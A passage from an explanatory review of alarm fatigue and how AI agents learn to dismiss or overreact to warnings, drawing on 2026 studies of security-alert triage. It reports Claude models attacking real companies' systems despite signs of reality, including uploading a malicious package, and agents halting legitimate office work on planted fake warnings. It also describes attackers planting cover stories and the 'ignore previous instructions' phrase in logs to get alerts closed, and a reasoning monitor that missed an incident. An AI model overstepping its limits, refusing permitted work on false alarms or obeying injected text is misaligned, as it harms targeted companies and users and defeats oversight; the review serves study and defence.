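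Overload explains that result better, since a true alarm takes at least as much time as a false one. Overload also fits Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment. The Dutch nurses said they responded more slowly when caring for another patient or preparing medicine, although they did not feel they received more alarms in a shift than they could handle.

Dulled attention, inference and overload may all operate at once. A nurse who has heard forty harmless alarms in two hours may be tired, sceptical and busy. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing equally busy shifts with the same number of alarms but different shares of true ones, though none of these hospital studies did. For now, inference and overload together explain the hospital results better than dulled attention alone, mainly because nurses were selective about which alarms they answered.

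A slowdown at the end of a nurse's shift is no reason to expect one in an AI agent, because software does not get tired. If a language-model agent responds less to its thousandth alarm than to its first, the cause must be something else, such as the contents or length of its record, or changes from further training. Software can still infer that an alarm is unreliable, as the warehouse agent did after 91 false alarms, and it can run out of checks. An agent that has stored a low estimate of an alarm's reliability will also keep that estimate overnight, while rest may restore a nurse's attention.

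## How training rewards can teach an AI agent to dismiss alarms

Developers can train an agent by scoring how it responds to alarms. Any such scoring rule implies a threshold chance of danger, below which dismissing an alarm scores higher on average than responding to it. Training tends to teach the agent to dismiss alarms when the chance of danger is below this threshold, even if the designer never calculated it.

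### The threshold implied by a reward

Canale, who simulated attacks on a Google-like network, also trained a small language model to triage the alerts, which means deciding which ones to close and which to pass on to a person. The model could close an alert as benign, send it for review or call it malicious. Its verdict earned these scores:

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is false |
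|---|---|---|
| Close | −1 | +1 |
| Send for review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

Suppose an alert has a chance p of being an attack. Closing it earns 1 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, which averages 1 − 2p. Sending it for review earns 0.5p on average. Closing therefore pays better when

1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, calling it malicious gives an average reward of 1.5p − 0.5, which is higher than the reward for asking for a review only when p is above 0.5. A model that maximised this reward would close every alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack and ask for a review only when the chance was between 40% and 50%.

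The threshold depends on the differences between scores within each column, so it can be high even though closing an attack earns the lowest score. Closing an attack instead of reviewing it loses 1.5 points, while reviewing a false alert instead of closing it loses 1. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. Under this reward, a missed attack is only one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary review. In the warehouse, a missed leak is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary check, which gives a threshold of 1%. A warehouse agent that followed Canale's reward would dismiss every leak alarm, because only 1.9% of them are true. To lower the threshold to 1%, the designer would have to change the score for closing an attack from −1 to −98.5.

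Rewards for answering questions also set a threshold, the confidence above which answering scores better on average than saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that the threshold is zero on tests that score answers only as right or wrong, so a guess is always worth making. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The threshold is then λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. An agent that closes an alert is in effect answering "safe", and a small penalty for being wrong encourages it to guess.

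A model may not learn the threshold that its reward implies. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. But in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested several changes to reinforcement learning on a larger model, including a reward that followed whatever threshold was requested in the prompt, and found no consistent gains.

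Simply telling a model the threshold may do even less. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

### Triage in a simulated company

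Canale's simulated company had 200 employees, 343 computers and 23 services running on 166 machines. The simulation included 26 types of attack, among them a compromised laptop and an insider abusing emergency access. It also included harmless activity that resembled an attack, such as engineers dealing with an outage. A program combined weak signals about each person, device or service into a risk score and raised an alert when the score was high enough. There were about 85 alerts a day. For each one, a language model received up to 25 of the underlying events and some background, such as an employee's role and usual working hours.

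Canale first tested two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, without training them for the task. They removed about 90% of the false alerts, from 32.7 a day to about 3, but they also closed many real ones. Of the 39 attacks that had raised an alert, flash-lite closed every alert for 17 (44%) and Gemini 4 for 12 (31%), so no analyst would have seen those attacks.

An attacker could get more alarms dismissed by writing a cover story into the logs. A fake maintenance ticket often worked, while planted commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely did. Canale let a simulated attacker see each verdict and try again up to eight times. The attacker persuaded flash-lite to close 56% of the cases that the model had not closed on its own. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, at 17% within four tries.

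### What reinforcement learning did to a small model

Canale trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The training data contained 1,208 alerts, 57% of them on attacks. Canale first used supervised training to teach the model to reproduce the correct verdicts, then applied reinforcement learning with the reward in the table above.

When the training data included every attack type, the model wrongly closed 27% of attack alerts after supervised training and 16% after reinforcement learning. Flash-lite wrongly closed 45% of the same alerts.

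The results reversed when Canale left ten attack types out of the training data. The table shows the share of alerts each version closed, for 170 alerts on familiar attack types, 83 on unseen types and 159 false alerts.

| Training | Familiar attacks | Unseen attacks | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
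| One pass, then reinforcement learning (3 runs) | 14–34% | 57–86% | 94–99% |
| The same, held close to the starting model (1 run) | 17% | 71% | 95% |
| The same as the three runs, but with a fivefold penalty for closing an attack (2 runs) | 14–18% | 43–70% | 96% |

In all six runs, reinforcement learning made the model close more alerts of every kind. Wrongful closures rose most for unseen attacks, from 36% to between 43% and 86%. A second pass of supervised training instead reduced wrongful closures, while the model still closed just as many false alerts.

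Only four of the ten unseen attack types produced alerts that reached the model, and 56 of the 83 alerts came from one type, the use of emergency access when there was no emergency. After reinforcement learning, the model closed between 41 and 55 of those 56. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make a model dismiss a kind of attack it has not seen, but weaker evidence of how often this happens across different kinds.

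The 40% threshold could explain these results. An unfamiliar attack probably looks less suspicious to the model than a familiar one, so more unfamiliar attacks would fall below 40%, and a model that had learned to follow the reward would close their alarms. Canale calls this a hypothesis because the model's real estimate of p is unknown. The trained models stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, as did every example in their supervised training.

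The same reward had earlier reduced wrongful closures when the model trained on every attack type, which also complicates the explanation. Reinforcement learning may pull a model towards a certain rate of closures from above or below, as Canale suggests, but only one run showed a fall.

If the hypothesis is right, the problem would be worse in a real company, which would face far fewer attacks than the simulation's total of about 49 a day on 200 people. With fewer attacks, most alerts would probably have much less than a 40% chance of being real, and a model that followed this reward would close nearly all of them.

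### Why a larger penalty did not reliably help

The obvious remedy, a heavier penalty for closing an attack alert, helped in only one of two runs. Canale raised the penalty from 1 to 5, which lowers the threshold from 40% to about 15% (1/6.5). In one run, the share of unseen attack alerts that the model closed fell from 57% to 43%. In the other, it rose from 68% to 70%.

The training method helps to explain this. It is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and it has the model answer each alert eight times. It then measures each answer against the rest of its group:

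advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the alert is an attack, and in eight answers the model closes it once and sends it for review seven times. If the penalty for closing it is 1, the closure gets a reward of −1, each review gets 0.5, and the closure's advantage is −2.47. Raising the penalty to 5 puts the closure's reward 3.7 times as far below the average, but it also makes the standard deviation 3.7 times as large, so the advantage is still −2.47 and the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty can matter only if the group contains at least three different rewards, for instance because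 another answer calls the alert malicious.

Groups with only closures and reviews also lose the difference in size between the two kinds of error. If the alert is false and the model closes it once in eight answers, that closure has an advantage of +2.47, exactly the opposite of its advantage for an attack. For alerts that the model cannot tell apart, training then favours closing whenever fewer than half are attacks. In such groups the effective threshold is 50%, whatever penalty the designer chose. (This ignores some smaller rewards that Canale gave for citing the right evidence.)

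The model also had little to learn from. When all eight answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run had any differences in reward. Chance may therefore account for much of the variation between runs. Canale concludes that a proper test would have to change which outcome earns the higher reward, rather than the size of the penalty for a closure.

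### Discounting rules that fire often

The system was already discounting alarms before the language model saw them. The program that calculated risk scores gave less weight to detection rules that fired often:

weight = score / (1 + firings per day / 10)

A rule that fires ten times a day keeps half its weight, and one that fires 300 times a day keeps about 3%. Discounting rules this way is sensible if the ones that fire most often are mostly wrong. Overall, it cut false alerts from 290 a day to 30 while the system still found 62% of attacks.

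However, the formula counts how often a rule fires, not how often it is right. One signal marked any program that had never run in the company before. The system found 70% of the attacks that used new malicious software when employees installed no new harmless programs, but only 5% when they installed 300 a day. Giving the signal less weight was reasonable because it had become much less informative, but the system had little else to detect these attacks with.

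A separate classifier that examined the software itself found 95% of the attacks at the same rate of installations, with fewer than two false alerts a day. But it raised 57 false alerts a day when the harmless programs came from development tools it had not seen in training.

### Limiting what the model can close

Canale got better results by using a fixed policy to limit when the model could close alerts. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts, as did some rare and severe signals. The model could close the others only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. Over three simulations, the system detected 127 attacks, and the policy sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the remaining 25 attacks.

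The policy did less well on three new simulations, where it missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. It also could not help with attacks that never raised an alert. The whole system found 88% of attacks of the types Canale used to tune the detection rules, but only 17% of attacks of the types left out of tuning.

The choice of model still mattered. On the same 25 attacks given to Gemini 4, the small model missed 15 after one pass of supervised training and 4 after reinforcement learning. After two supervised passes it missed none, but let through 10.2 false alerts a day. The confidence requirement did not restrain the small model, which always reported a confidence of exactly 0.9.

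Some of the improvement came from better alerts rather than from the policy. In one simulation, 37% of attacks remained flagged after Gemini 4 triaged the original alerts. This rose to 67% with alerts from a system that also linked related people and machines and used tuned rules. The number of false alerts was the same.

### Using the alarm itself as a penalty

Canale could reward correct verdicts because the simulator recorded which alerts were attacks. In the real world, a designer often doesn't know which of an agent's actions were dangerous, and may instead penalise the agent whenever an alarm sounds.

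Suppose each alarm carries a penalty P. A dangerous action sets off the alarm with probability h, the hit rate, and a safe action does so with probability f, the false-alarm rate. The average penalties are P × h and P × f. The part of the penalty that depends on real danger is the difference between them:

P × h − P × f = P × (h − f)

The remaining P × f applies to safe and dangerous actions alike, so it gives the agent no reason to choose the safe one.

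For the warehouse's leak detector, h − f is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, so the penalty for real danger shrinks by only a tenth, even though 98% of the alarms are false. The rarity of leaks lowers precision but does not affect the average penalty for a safe or a dangerous action. An alarm that is nearly always wrong can therefore still be a good training signal if the agent tries each kind of action often enough to learn the averages.

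The shrinkage can still change what the agent does. Suppose a dangerous shortcut raises a robot's reward by 8 units and the designer sets P, the penalty for triggering the alarm, at 10. With a perfect alarm, the robot avoids the shortcut. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the shortcut adds only 7 to the expected penalty, so the robot takes it. If the designer knows both rates, dividing P by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (h − f) restores the intended penalty.

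That correction assumes all safe actions have the same false-alarm rate. If cleaning fluid often sets off the vapour alarm, a cleaning robot may learn to stop cleaning. Even if the rates are equal, every action carries an average penalty of P × f, so an agent can reduce its penalties by doing less.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same factor when they analysed language models trained with an unreliable grader. Here, h is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their mathematical model predicts that training improves the agent if h − f is positive, has no overall effect if it is zero, and makes the agent worse if it is negative. They tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code, using deliberately corrupted grades. As predicted, training switched between improving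 the model and making it worse at h − f = 0.

Their analysis also predicts that noise slows learning but doesn't change its final result, as long as h − f is positive. This is reassuring only when the noisy grade is the agent's whole reward. The robot weighs its penalty against the 8 units it can save, so a smaller penalty can change its final choice as well as how fast it learns.

### False stops that cut off learning

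An emergency stop penalises an agent and ends its attempt. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained agents on simulated tasks such as landing a spacecraft. A simulated supervisor stopped the agent when it acted badly, and each stop gave a reward of −1. One training method taught the agent only to avoid stops. The other also kept its behaviour close to that of an earlier agent that partly knew how to land.

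Missed stops only weaken the penalty. If the supervisor misses 80% of needed stops, the average reward when a stop is needed is −0.2 instead of −1. False stops do additional harm because the agent never experiences the rest of the attempt. Even a 1% chance of a false stop at each step would end about 87% of 200-step attempts early.

Without noise, agents trained with the second method landed successfully 99% of the time. They still succeeded 95% of the time when the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop. Their success rate was 91% when false stops would have interrupted 90% of good attempts, but fell to 61% when false stops would have interrupted 99%. These rates are hard to compare because Pronovost and colleagues measured false stops per attempt but misses per step, and a supervisor who misses one dangerous step may catch the next.

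The method that only avoided stops succeeded 66% of the time without noise, and did worse than the other method at every noise level. When the supervisor intervened only if the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground, an agent trained this way learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

A stop can act as a penalty even if its reward is zero. If training treats a stop as the end of all rewards, the agent learns to avoid stops to keep collecting rewards. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with no explicit penalty, and the agent avoided stops so strongly that it no longer completed the task. They solved this by estimating the value of what would have happened next and including it in training.

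### Learning from one-bit warnings

Other agents learn by revising written instructions instead of changing the model itself. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave a language model five small grid puzzles, each with a hidden danger. After every three attempts, the model was shown which steps had triggered a danger warning and rewrote its instructions. The warning was a single bit, with no explanation of what was wrong.

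Gallego then added false warnings to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of safe steps. Dangerous steps always triggered a warning, so h was 100%. Gallego told the model that some warnings might be false, but not how many.

| Puzzle | Hidden danger | Effect of false warnings on the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch | Pressing a button that disables the off switch | None at any rate |
| Whisky and Gold | Taking an item that makes later moves random | None at any rate |
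| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner for good | 19% lower at rates of 10% or more |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a forbidden tile when nobody is watching | 59% lower at rates of 20% or more |
| Boat Race | Going the wrong way round the track | Fell from 20 to −10 at 5%, but recovered at higher rates |

At the highest noise rate, the average score was only 15% lower than without noise. But this average may overstate how well the agents recognised false warnings, because an agent could have ignored the warnings in two puzzles and still done well. In Whisky and Gold, agents that received no warnings also found the safe route, because the random moves reduced the reward they could see. In Boat Race, the model already went the right way under its original instructions.

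Off Switch is better evidence. Agents without warnings kept pressing the dangerous button, while the agent with warnings learned to avoid it even when half of all safe steps also triggered a warning. The danger always came from the same button, which probably made the pattern easy to find.

Absent Supervisor shows that noise can lead an agent to neglect a real danger. At noise rates of 20% or more, the agent's score fell to 17, the typical score of agents that received no warnings. The forbidden tile still triggered a warning every time, but the agent no longer learned to avoid it.

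The dip in Boat Race is harder to explain. Gallego suggests that a few false warnings mislead the model about which action is dangerous, while many prompt it to look for repeated patterns. One set of instructions counted an action as dangerous only if it had triggered warnings at the same place in at least two attempts. With a 10% rate of false warnings, this rule would wrongly count a safe step as dangerous only about 3% of the time over three attempts. At 50%, it would make that mistake half the time, so it cannot explain the good results at the highest rate. Each run had only nine attempts, so the dip may be due to chance.

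The warnings were still valuable in Boat Race. Agents that revised their instructions using only the reward started out going the right way but usually ended up going the wrong way.

Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to do more harm than false ones, because an agent can filter out a false warning but cannot learn from one it never receives. Emergency stops may be different, since a false stop also cuts off whatever the agent would have learned next.

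## How current AI agents handle alerts and warnings

A company can have a general-purpose language model handle alerts by giving it search tools and instructions, without training it for the job. In tests, agents built this way have often closed alerts about real attacks. Agents also make the opposite mistakes, believing wrong answers from tools and stopping legitimate work because of a fake warning.

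### Five agents that missed attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test built from four days of recorded network activity. It contains 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them set off by an attack. For each alert, an agent searches the surrounding logs, then closes the alert or passes it to a human analyst.

The study compared five versions of the agent, all built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest made up to three searches and then decided. Another used each result to choose its next search. The other three also investigated before deciding. One took a majority vote among three separate investigations, one reviewed its own decision, and one wrote and answered questions as a check before giving a verdict.

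Every version missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts by closing them. The simplest version missed the fewest, and the one with checking questions missed the most (70.2%), although it processed more than six times as much text. The agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones, usually without finding any new record. The version with checking questions corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132.

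In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit to review. Their agents often accepted rumours that a series of true posts suggested but did not establish. The rumours were still accepted more than half the time when five agents voted or another model reviewed the same posts.

All 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, so missing 40% of them does not mean missing 40% of attacks. All but five came from the campaign's early stage, when the attacker was scanning websites for weaknesses. Even the worst version forwarded 67 of the alerts, so an analyst would probably have noticed the campaign. Canale's simulation, which counted whole attacks, is more worrying because Gemini 4 closed every alert for 31% of the attacks that had raised any.

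### When a search finds nothing

The agents' main failure was treating an empty search as proof of safety. The table shows how often three of the versions closed attack alerts when their searches found records and when they found none.

| Version of the agent | Attack alerts closed when no search found a record | Attack alerts closed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three searches, then a decision | 80.0% | 27.6% |
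| Step-by-step search | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Search, then review of its own decision | 96.2% | 37.6% |

An empty search is good evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found something during an attack, and these searches did not meet that condition. In 1,148 investigations across the five versions, agents closed an alert after finding no records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were about attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so finding nothing barely changed the odds of an attack. By contrast, when the warehouse's leak detector doesn't go off, the odds of a leak fall by a factor of 19.

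Scanning attacks are easy to miss with a narrow search. The attacker requests many addresses on a website, some only once, so an agent that searches for one of those addresses may find only the alert it already has. Tsegai and colleagues describe a missed attack of this kind.

Further searching did not reliably help. The step-by-step agent escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. The empty searches may not have caused the misses, since an alert that is hard to investigate might produce both. By contrast, agents closed nearly all false alerts whether or not they had found any records.

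A much simpler program could have done better on this sample by passing on every alert from two detection rules, both for failed requests to a web server, and closing the rest. Without any searching, it would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts (97.8%) and passed on no false ones. The agents could not learn this pattern because they started each investigation afresh and never found out which earlier alerts had been true. A security team that recorded its results might have noticed it within days.

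### Demanding more evidence before closing an alert

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, that requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on. One agent investigates and reaches a verdict. A critic examines the verdict and the evidence without seeing the investigator's reasoning, and a judge then decides or asks for another round of searches. Under the system's instructions, closing an alert is the higher-stakes decision, and a search that finds nothing is not enough to justify it.

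AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier versions. Of the 230 alerts it sent, 218 were about the attack. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before sending one to analysts. Each alert cost about 11 cents to process, compared with 1.6 cents for the cheapest earlier version.

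Most of the improvement may not have required a critic or a judge. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts and 246 false ones, the investigator working alone caught 50 attack alerts, as many as the full system. It forwarded five false alerts instead of one, but used less than a fifth as much text. It still had the new instructions and a cleaner search record that distinguished searches that found nothing from those that failed to run. The experiment did not test these two changes separately.

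The investigator's instructions also suited this particular attack, because they included a note that the alert may be the only available evidence of scanning. Tsegai and colleagues had refined the system on other alerts from the same four days, so it might do less well elsewhere. In a second recording with different attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and passed on only two of 317 false ones. That is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts are too few to measure its hit rate precisely.

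Models can report danger even when a check for alerts returns nothing. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested a model's advice against real American weather alerts. Under neutral instructions, the model reported some level of danger in 28 of 32 cases where there was none. Adding one sentence about how to treat the absence of an alert reduced this to 10 of 32. The full set of instructions reduced it to zero, and the model gave no false reassurance in the 66 hand-checked responses to real alerts. Developers should therefore tell an agent what an empty result means for each source. An empty official list of weather alerts is good evidence that no alert is in force, while an empty result from a search for a single web address shows very little.

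### Newer models and the share of true alerts

GPT-4.1 was well behind the best models by the time ALERT-BENCH appeared. Tsegai and colleagues tested other models only inside AIDA, and the results varied widely. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1's score. Gemma 4 31B caught every attack alert, but more than a third of the alerts it passed on were false. GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attack alerts despite the stricter rules. None of these tests shows whether a leading 2026 model in a simpler set-up would still close alerts after searches that return nothing.

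The benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 135 alerts and 25 longer investigations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than earlier models, especially on complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results for an agent built at Amazon, which recognised 97.1% of real incidents and rejected 73.4% of false alerts. The paper estimates that experienced human analysts under time pressure recognise about 85–90% of real incidents and reject about 70–80% of false alerts. By that estimate, the agent caught more attacks than people typically do and rejected false alerts about as well.

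Of the 794 cases in *SIR-Bench*, 475 (60%) were real incidents. Begimher and colleagues say that the share of false alerts, about 40%, is close to what working security teams see. Tsegai and colleagues instead describe analysts who process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different stages of the work. Begimher and colleagues based their cases on the records of an incident response team, which may receive alerts only after someone else has filtered them. They also turned some of what were originally false alarms into real incidents by replaying an attack.

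The share of incoming alerts that are real strongly affects what analysts receive from the agent. In the benchmark, about 84% of the alerts it passes on are real. If only 1% of incoming alerts were real and the agent's two rates stayed the same, analysts would receive about 27% of all alerts and miss about 3% of the incidents, but only about one in 28 of the alerts they received would be real.

AIDA would do better if the same 1% of alerts were real. It passed on only about 1.2% of false alerts in its main test, so nearly half of the alerts it sent to analysts would be real. This assumes it would perform as well at a company with many more kinds of harmless activity.

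### Agents that believe unreliable tools

An agent can also trust a source too much. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that 14 models received from their tools. When a web search returned a plausible wrong answer, the models repeated it to the user 68.0% of the time on average. They repeated false claims from another AI agent's report 40.1% of the time and wrong results from a tool that ran code 35.5% of the time.

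Gaps in the models' knowledge explain only part of this. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a tool, they switched to the wrong search result 56.4% of the time. Without a tool, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving altered search results. Even when the altered results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time on average. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeated about half of the plausible wrong search results.

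Some models questioned a tool's result in their written reasoning, and sometimes included the right answer there, but still gave the user the wrong one without a warning. Telling models to verify results reduced these errors for all three tools, and labelling a search result as unreliable reduced them in every model tested. So models can discount a source to some extent when told it is unreliable.

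An agent can do much worse with a misleading tool than with no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on a set of questions. The model scored 65.8 out of 100 when its searches worked properly, 52.7 when they returned nothing useful, and 2.8 when they consistently returned misleading text. A smaller model recovered most of its performance when only an early result was misleading and later ones were accurate.

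The same habit of taking a tool's output at face value may lead agents both to believe wrong results and to close alerts after empty searches. If so, agents need to judge how much each result should change their conclusion, and making them generally more sceptical of alarms would be the wrong remedy.

### False warnings that stop legitimate work

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested whether an outsider could stop an agent from doing its job by planting a false warning. The experiment used 51 office tasks that agents could safely complete. Xiao added a fake "urgent compliance hold" to a document or other text the agent would read, but left the official records unchanged. The table shows how often each model completed the ordinary task but failed the version with the fake warning.

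| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Telling the agents to be careful made all three easier to stop with fake warnings. Gemini changed the most, but it completed just as many ordinary tasks under either set of instructions. Testing it only on tasks without fake warnings would therefore have missed the problem.

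The wording of a warning also affected whether an agent stopped. In one small comparison, Xiao presented DeepSeek with the same real legal restriction, either as an explicit warning or as plain facts. DeepSeek stopped in all seven cases with the warning and in none of the seven without it. The wording made no difference in a separate set of publishing tasks, but the first result suggests that an agent can obey a false alarm because it sounds urgent and overlook a real hazard because it isn't labelled as one.

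Agents completed more tasks when they checked warnings than when they were only told to be generally cautious. Xiao told the agents to compare warnings with official records and labelled each piece of text by how trustworthy its source was. On 15 document tasks with fake warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the instructions to be generally cautious to 100%, DeepSeek's from 27% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. The experimenter supplied accurate labels, but a real company would have to produce its own. Forging the labels had little effect on these tasks because the agents could still consult the records. Changing the records made the agents stop in nearly every case, which is the right response if the official approval has really been withdrawn.

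### Signs that a simulation was real

AI agents have also disregarded evidence of danger when no one was testing how they would respond to it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

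In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems, probably security companies' automatic scanners, installed it. One leaked login details, which the model used to enter a company's live database.

Signs of the real internet had appeared throughout the run. Anthropic later showed each result the model had received to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. These copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described the results as part of the simulation, and for the rest it didn't address whether they were real.

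Anthropic's first report, in July, said that the models acted on a false belief that the systems were part of the exercise. The September assessment revised this, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The incident resembles discounting an alarm because the model's instructions gave it good reason to believe it was in a simulation, so it expected harmless explanations and kept finding them. Suppose an agent puts the chance that it is on the real internet at 1 in 1,000, and then sees something ten times as likely there as in a simulation. The chance rises to only about 1%, so it is still reasonable for the agent to believe it is in a simulation. But after three independent clues of that strength, the chance is about 50%. An agent that explains away each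 clue separately and then forgets it will never reach that point. In practice the clues may not be independent, since a realistic simulation would contain many realistic details.

At one point in a later test, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. If attacking a real company would do more than 20 times as much harm as pausing, then under the break-even rule the model should have paused to find out whether the target was real. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less instead of stopping. During the original run, it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

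However, the incident differs from ordinary discounting because Mythos 5 had not experienced a series of false alarms and no detector was sounding. Stronger evidence also did little to change its actions. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to uploading the package and added clearer signs of a real system. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. If it had been ignoring the clues only because it thought them unreliable, stronger clues should have made it act more carefully.

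When the results included an unambiguous statement that the system was a live computer on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the exercise made the model stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

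Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when given added clues that it lacked permission. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. The model stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most replays it continued the attack.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 task, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test may overstate what they would do on a real network.

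The same reasoning could also mislead some of the monitors that check an agent's behaviour. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

### Whether agents learn from an alarm's record

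Agents can learn which sources have been reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used the past answers of several AI colleagues to identify the most reliable one more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. On harder questions, two small models succeeded only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

AI agents can use a teammate's record to decide how much to check its work. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had six models play a survival game with a teammate. Checking the teammate's work used up resources, but accepting a wrong answer could be fatal. When the teammate was always right, four of the models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than copies of themselves with no memory of earlier rounds. The other two, which were smaller, showed little or no change.

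These models had learned that their checks rarely found anything, as the warehouse agent does when its alarms keep turning out to be false. Checking less was sensible because their teammate was always right, so the experiment does not show how a model would treat an alarm that was false 98% of the time but still worth checking.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models choose the right amount of checking. They created 324 situations in which a model made three decisions about an unreliable partner, such as whether to accept its work, pay for a check or use a backup. The rules gave all the relevant probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of situations. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

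Most of the weaker models ran unnecessary checks more often than they skipped worthwhile ones. In 32 situations where a check was not worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 ran one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Often the result could not have improved any later decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the opposite mistake, skipping the check in eight of the 42 situations where one was worthwhile.

Some models also shared the short-sightedness of the agent that stopped checking after 91 false alarms. In 15 situations, accepting a slightly worse immediate result on the first choice would reveal something useful for later rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol always made that choice, Sonnet did so once, and Haiku never did. Sonnet did accept an immediate loss for information when it was offered as an explicit check. In seven related situations, it chose the useful check every time, but never chose to learn the same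 kind of thing through ordinary work. A designer who wants an agent to keep learning about a noisy alarm might therefore do better to offer an explicit option to test it.

Giving Chu and Huang's models exact probabilities produced mixed results. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but made three new mistakes. The small model that Ding and colleagues tested on boxes with a hidden prize improved far more when given probabilities. Probabilities may have helped Chu and Huang's models less because they already knew the rules and had to plan several steps ahead.

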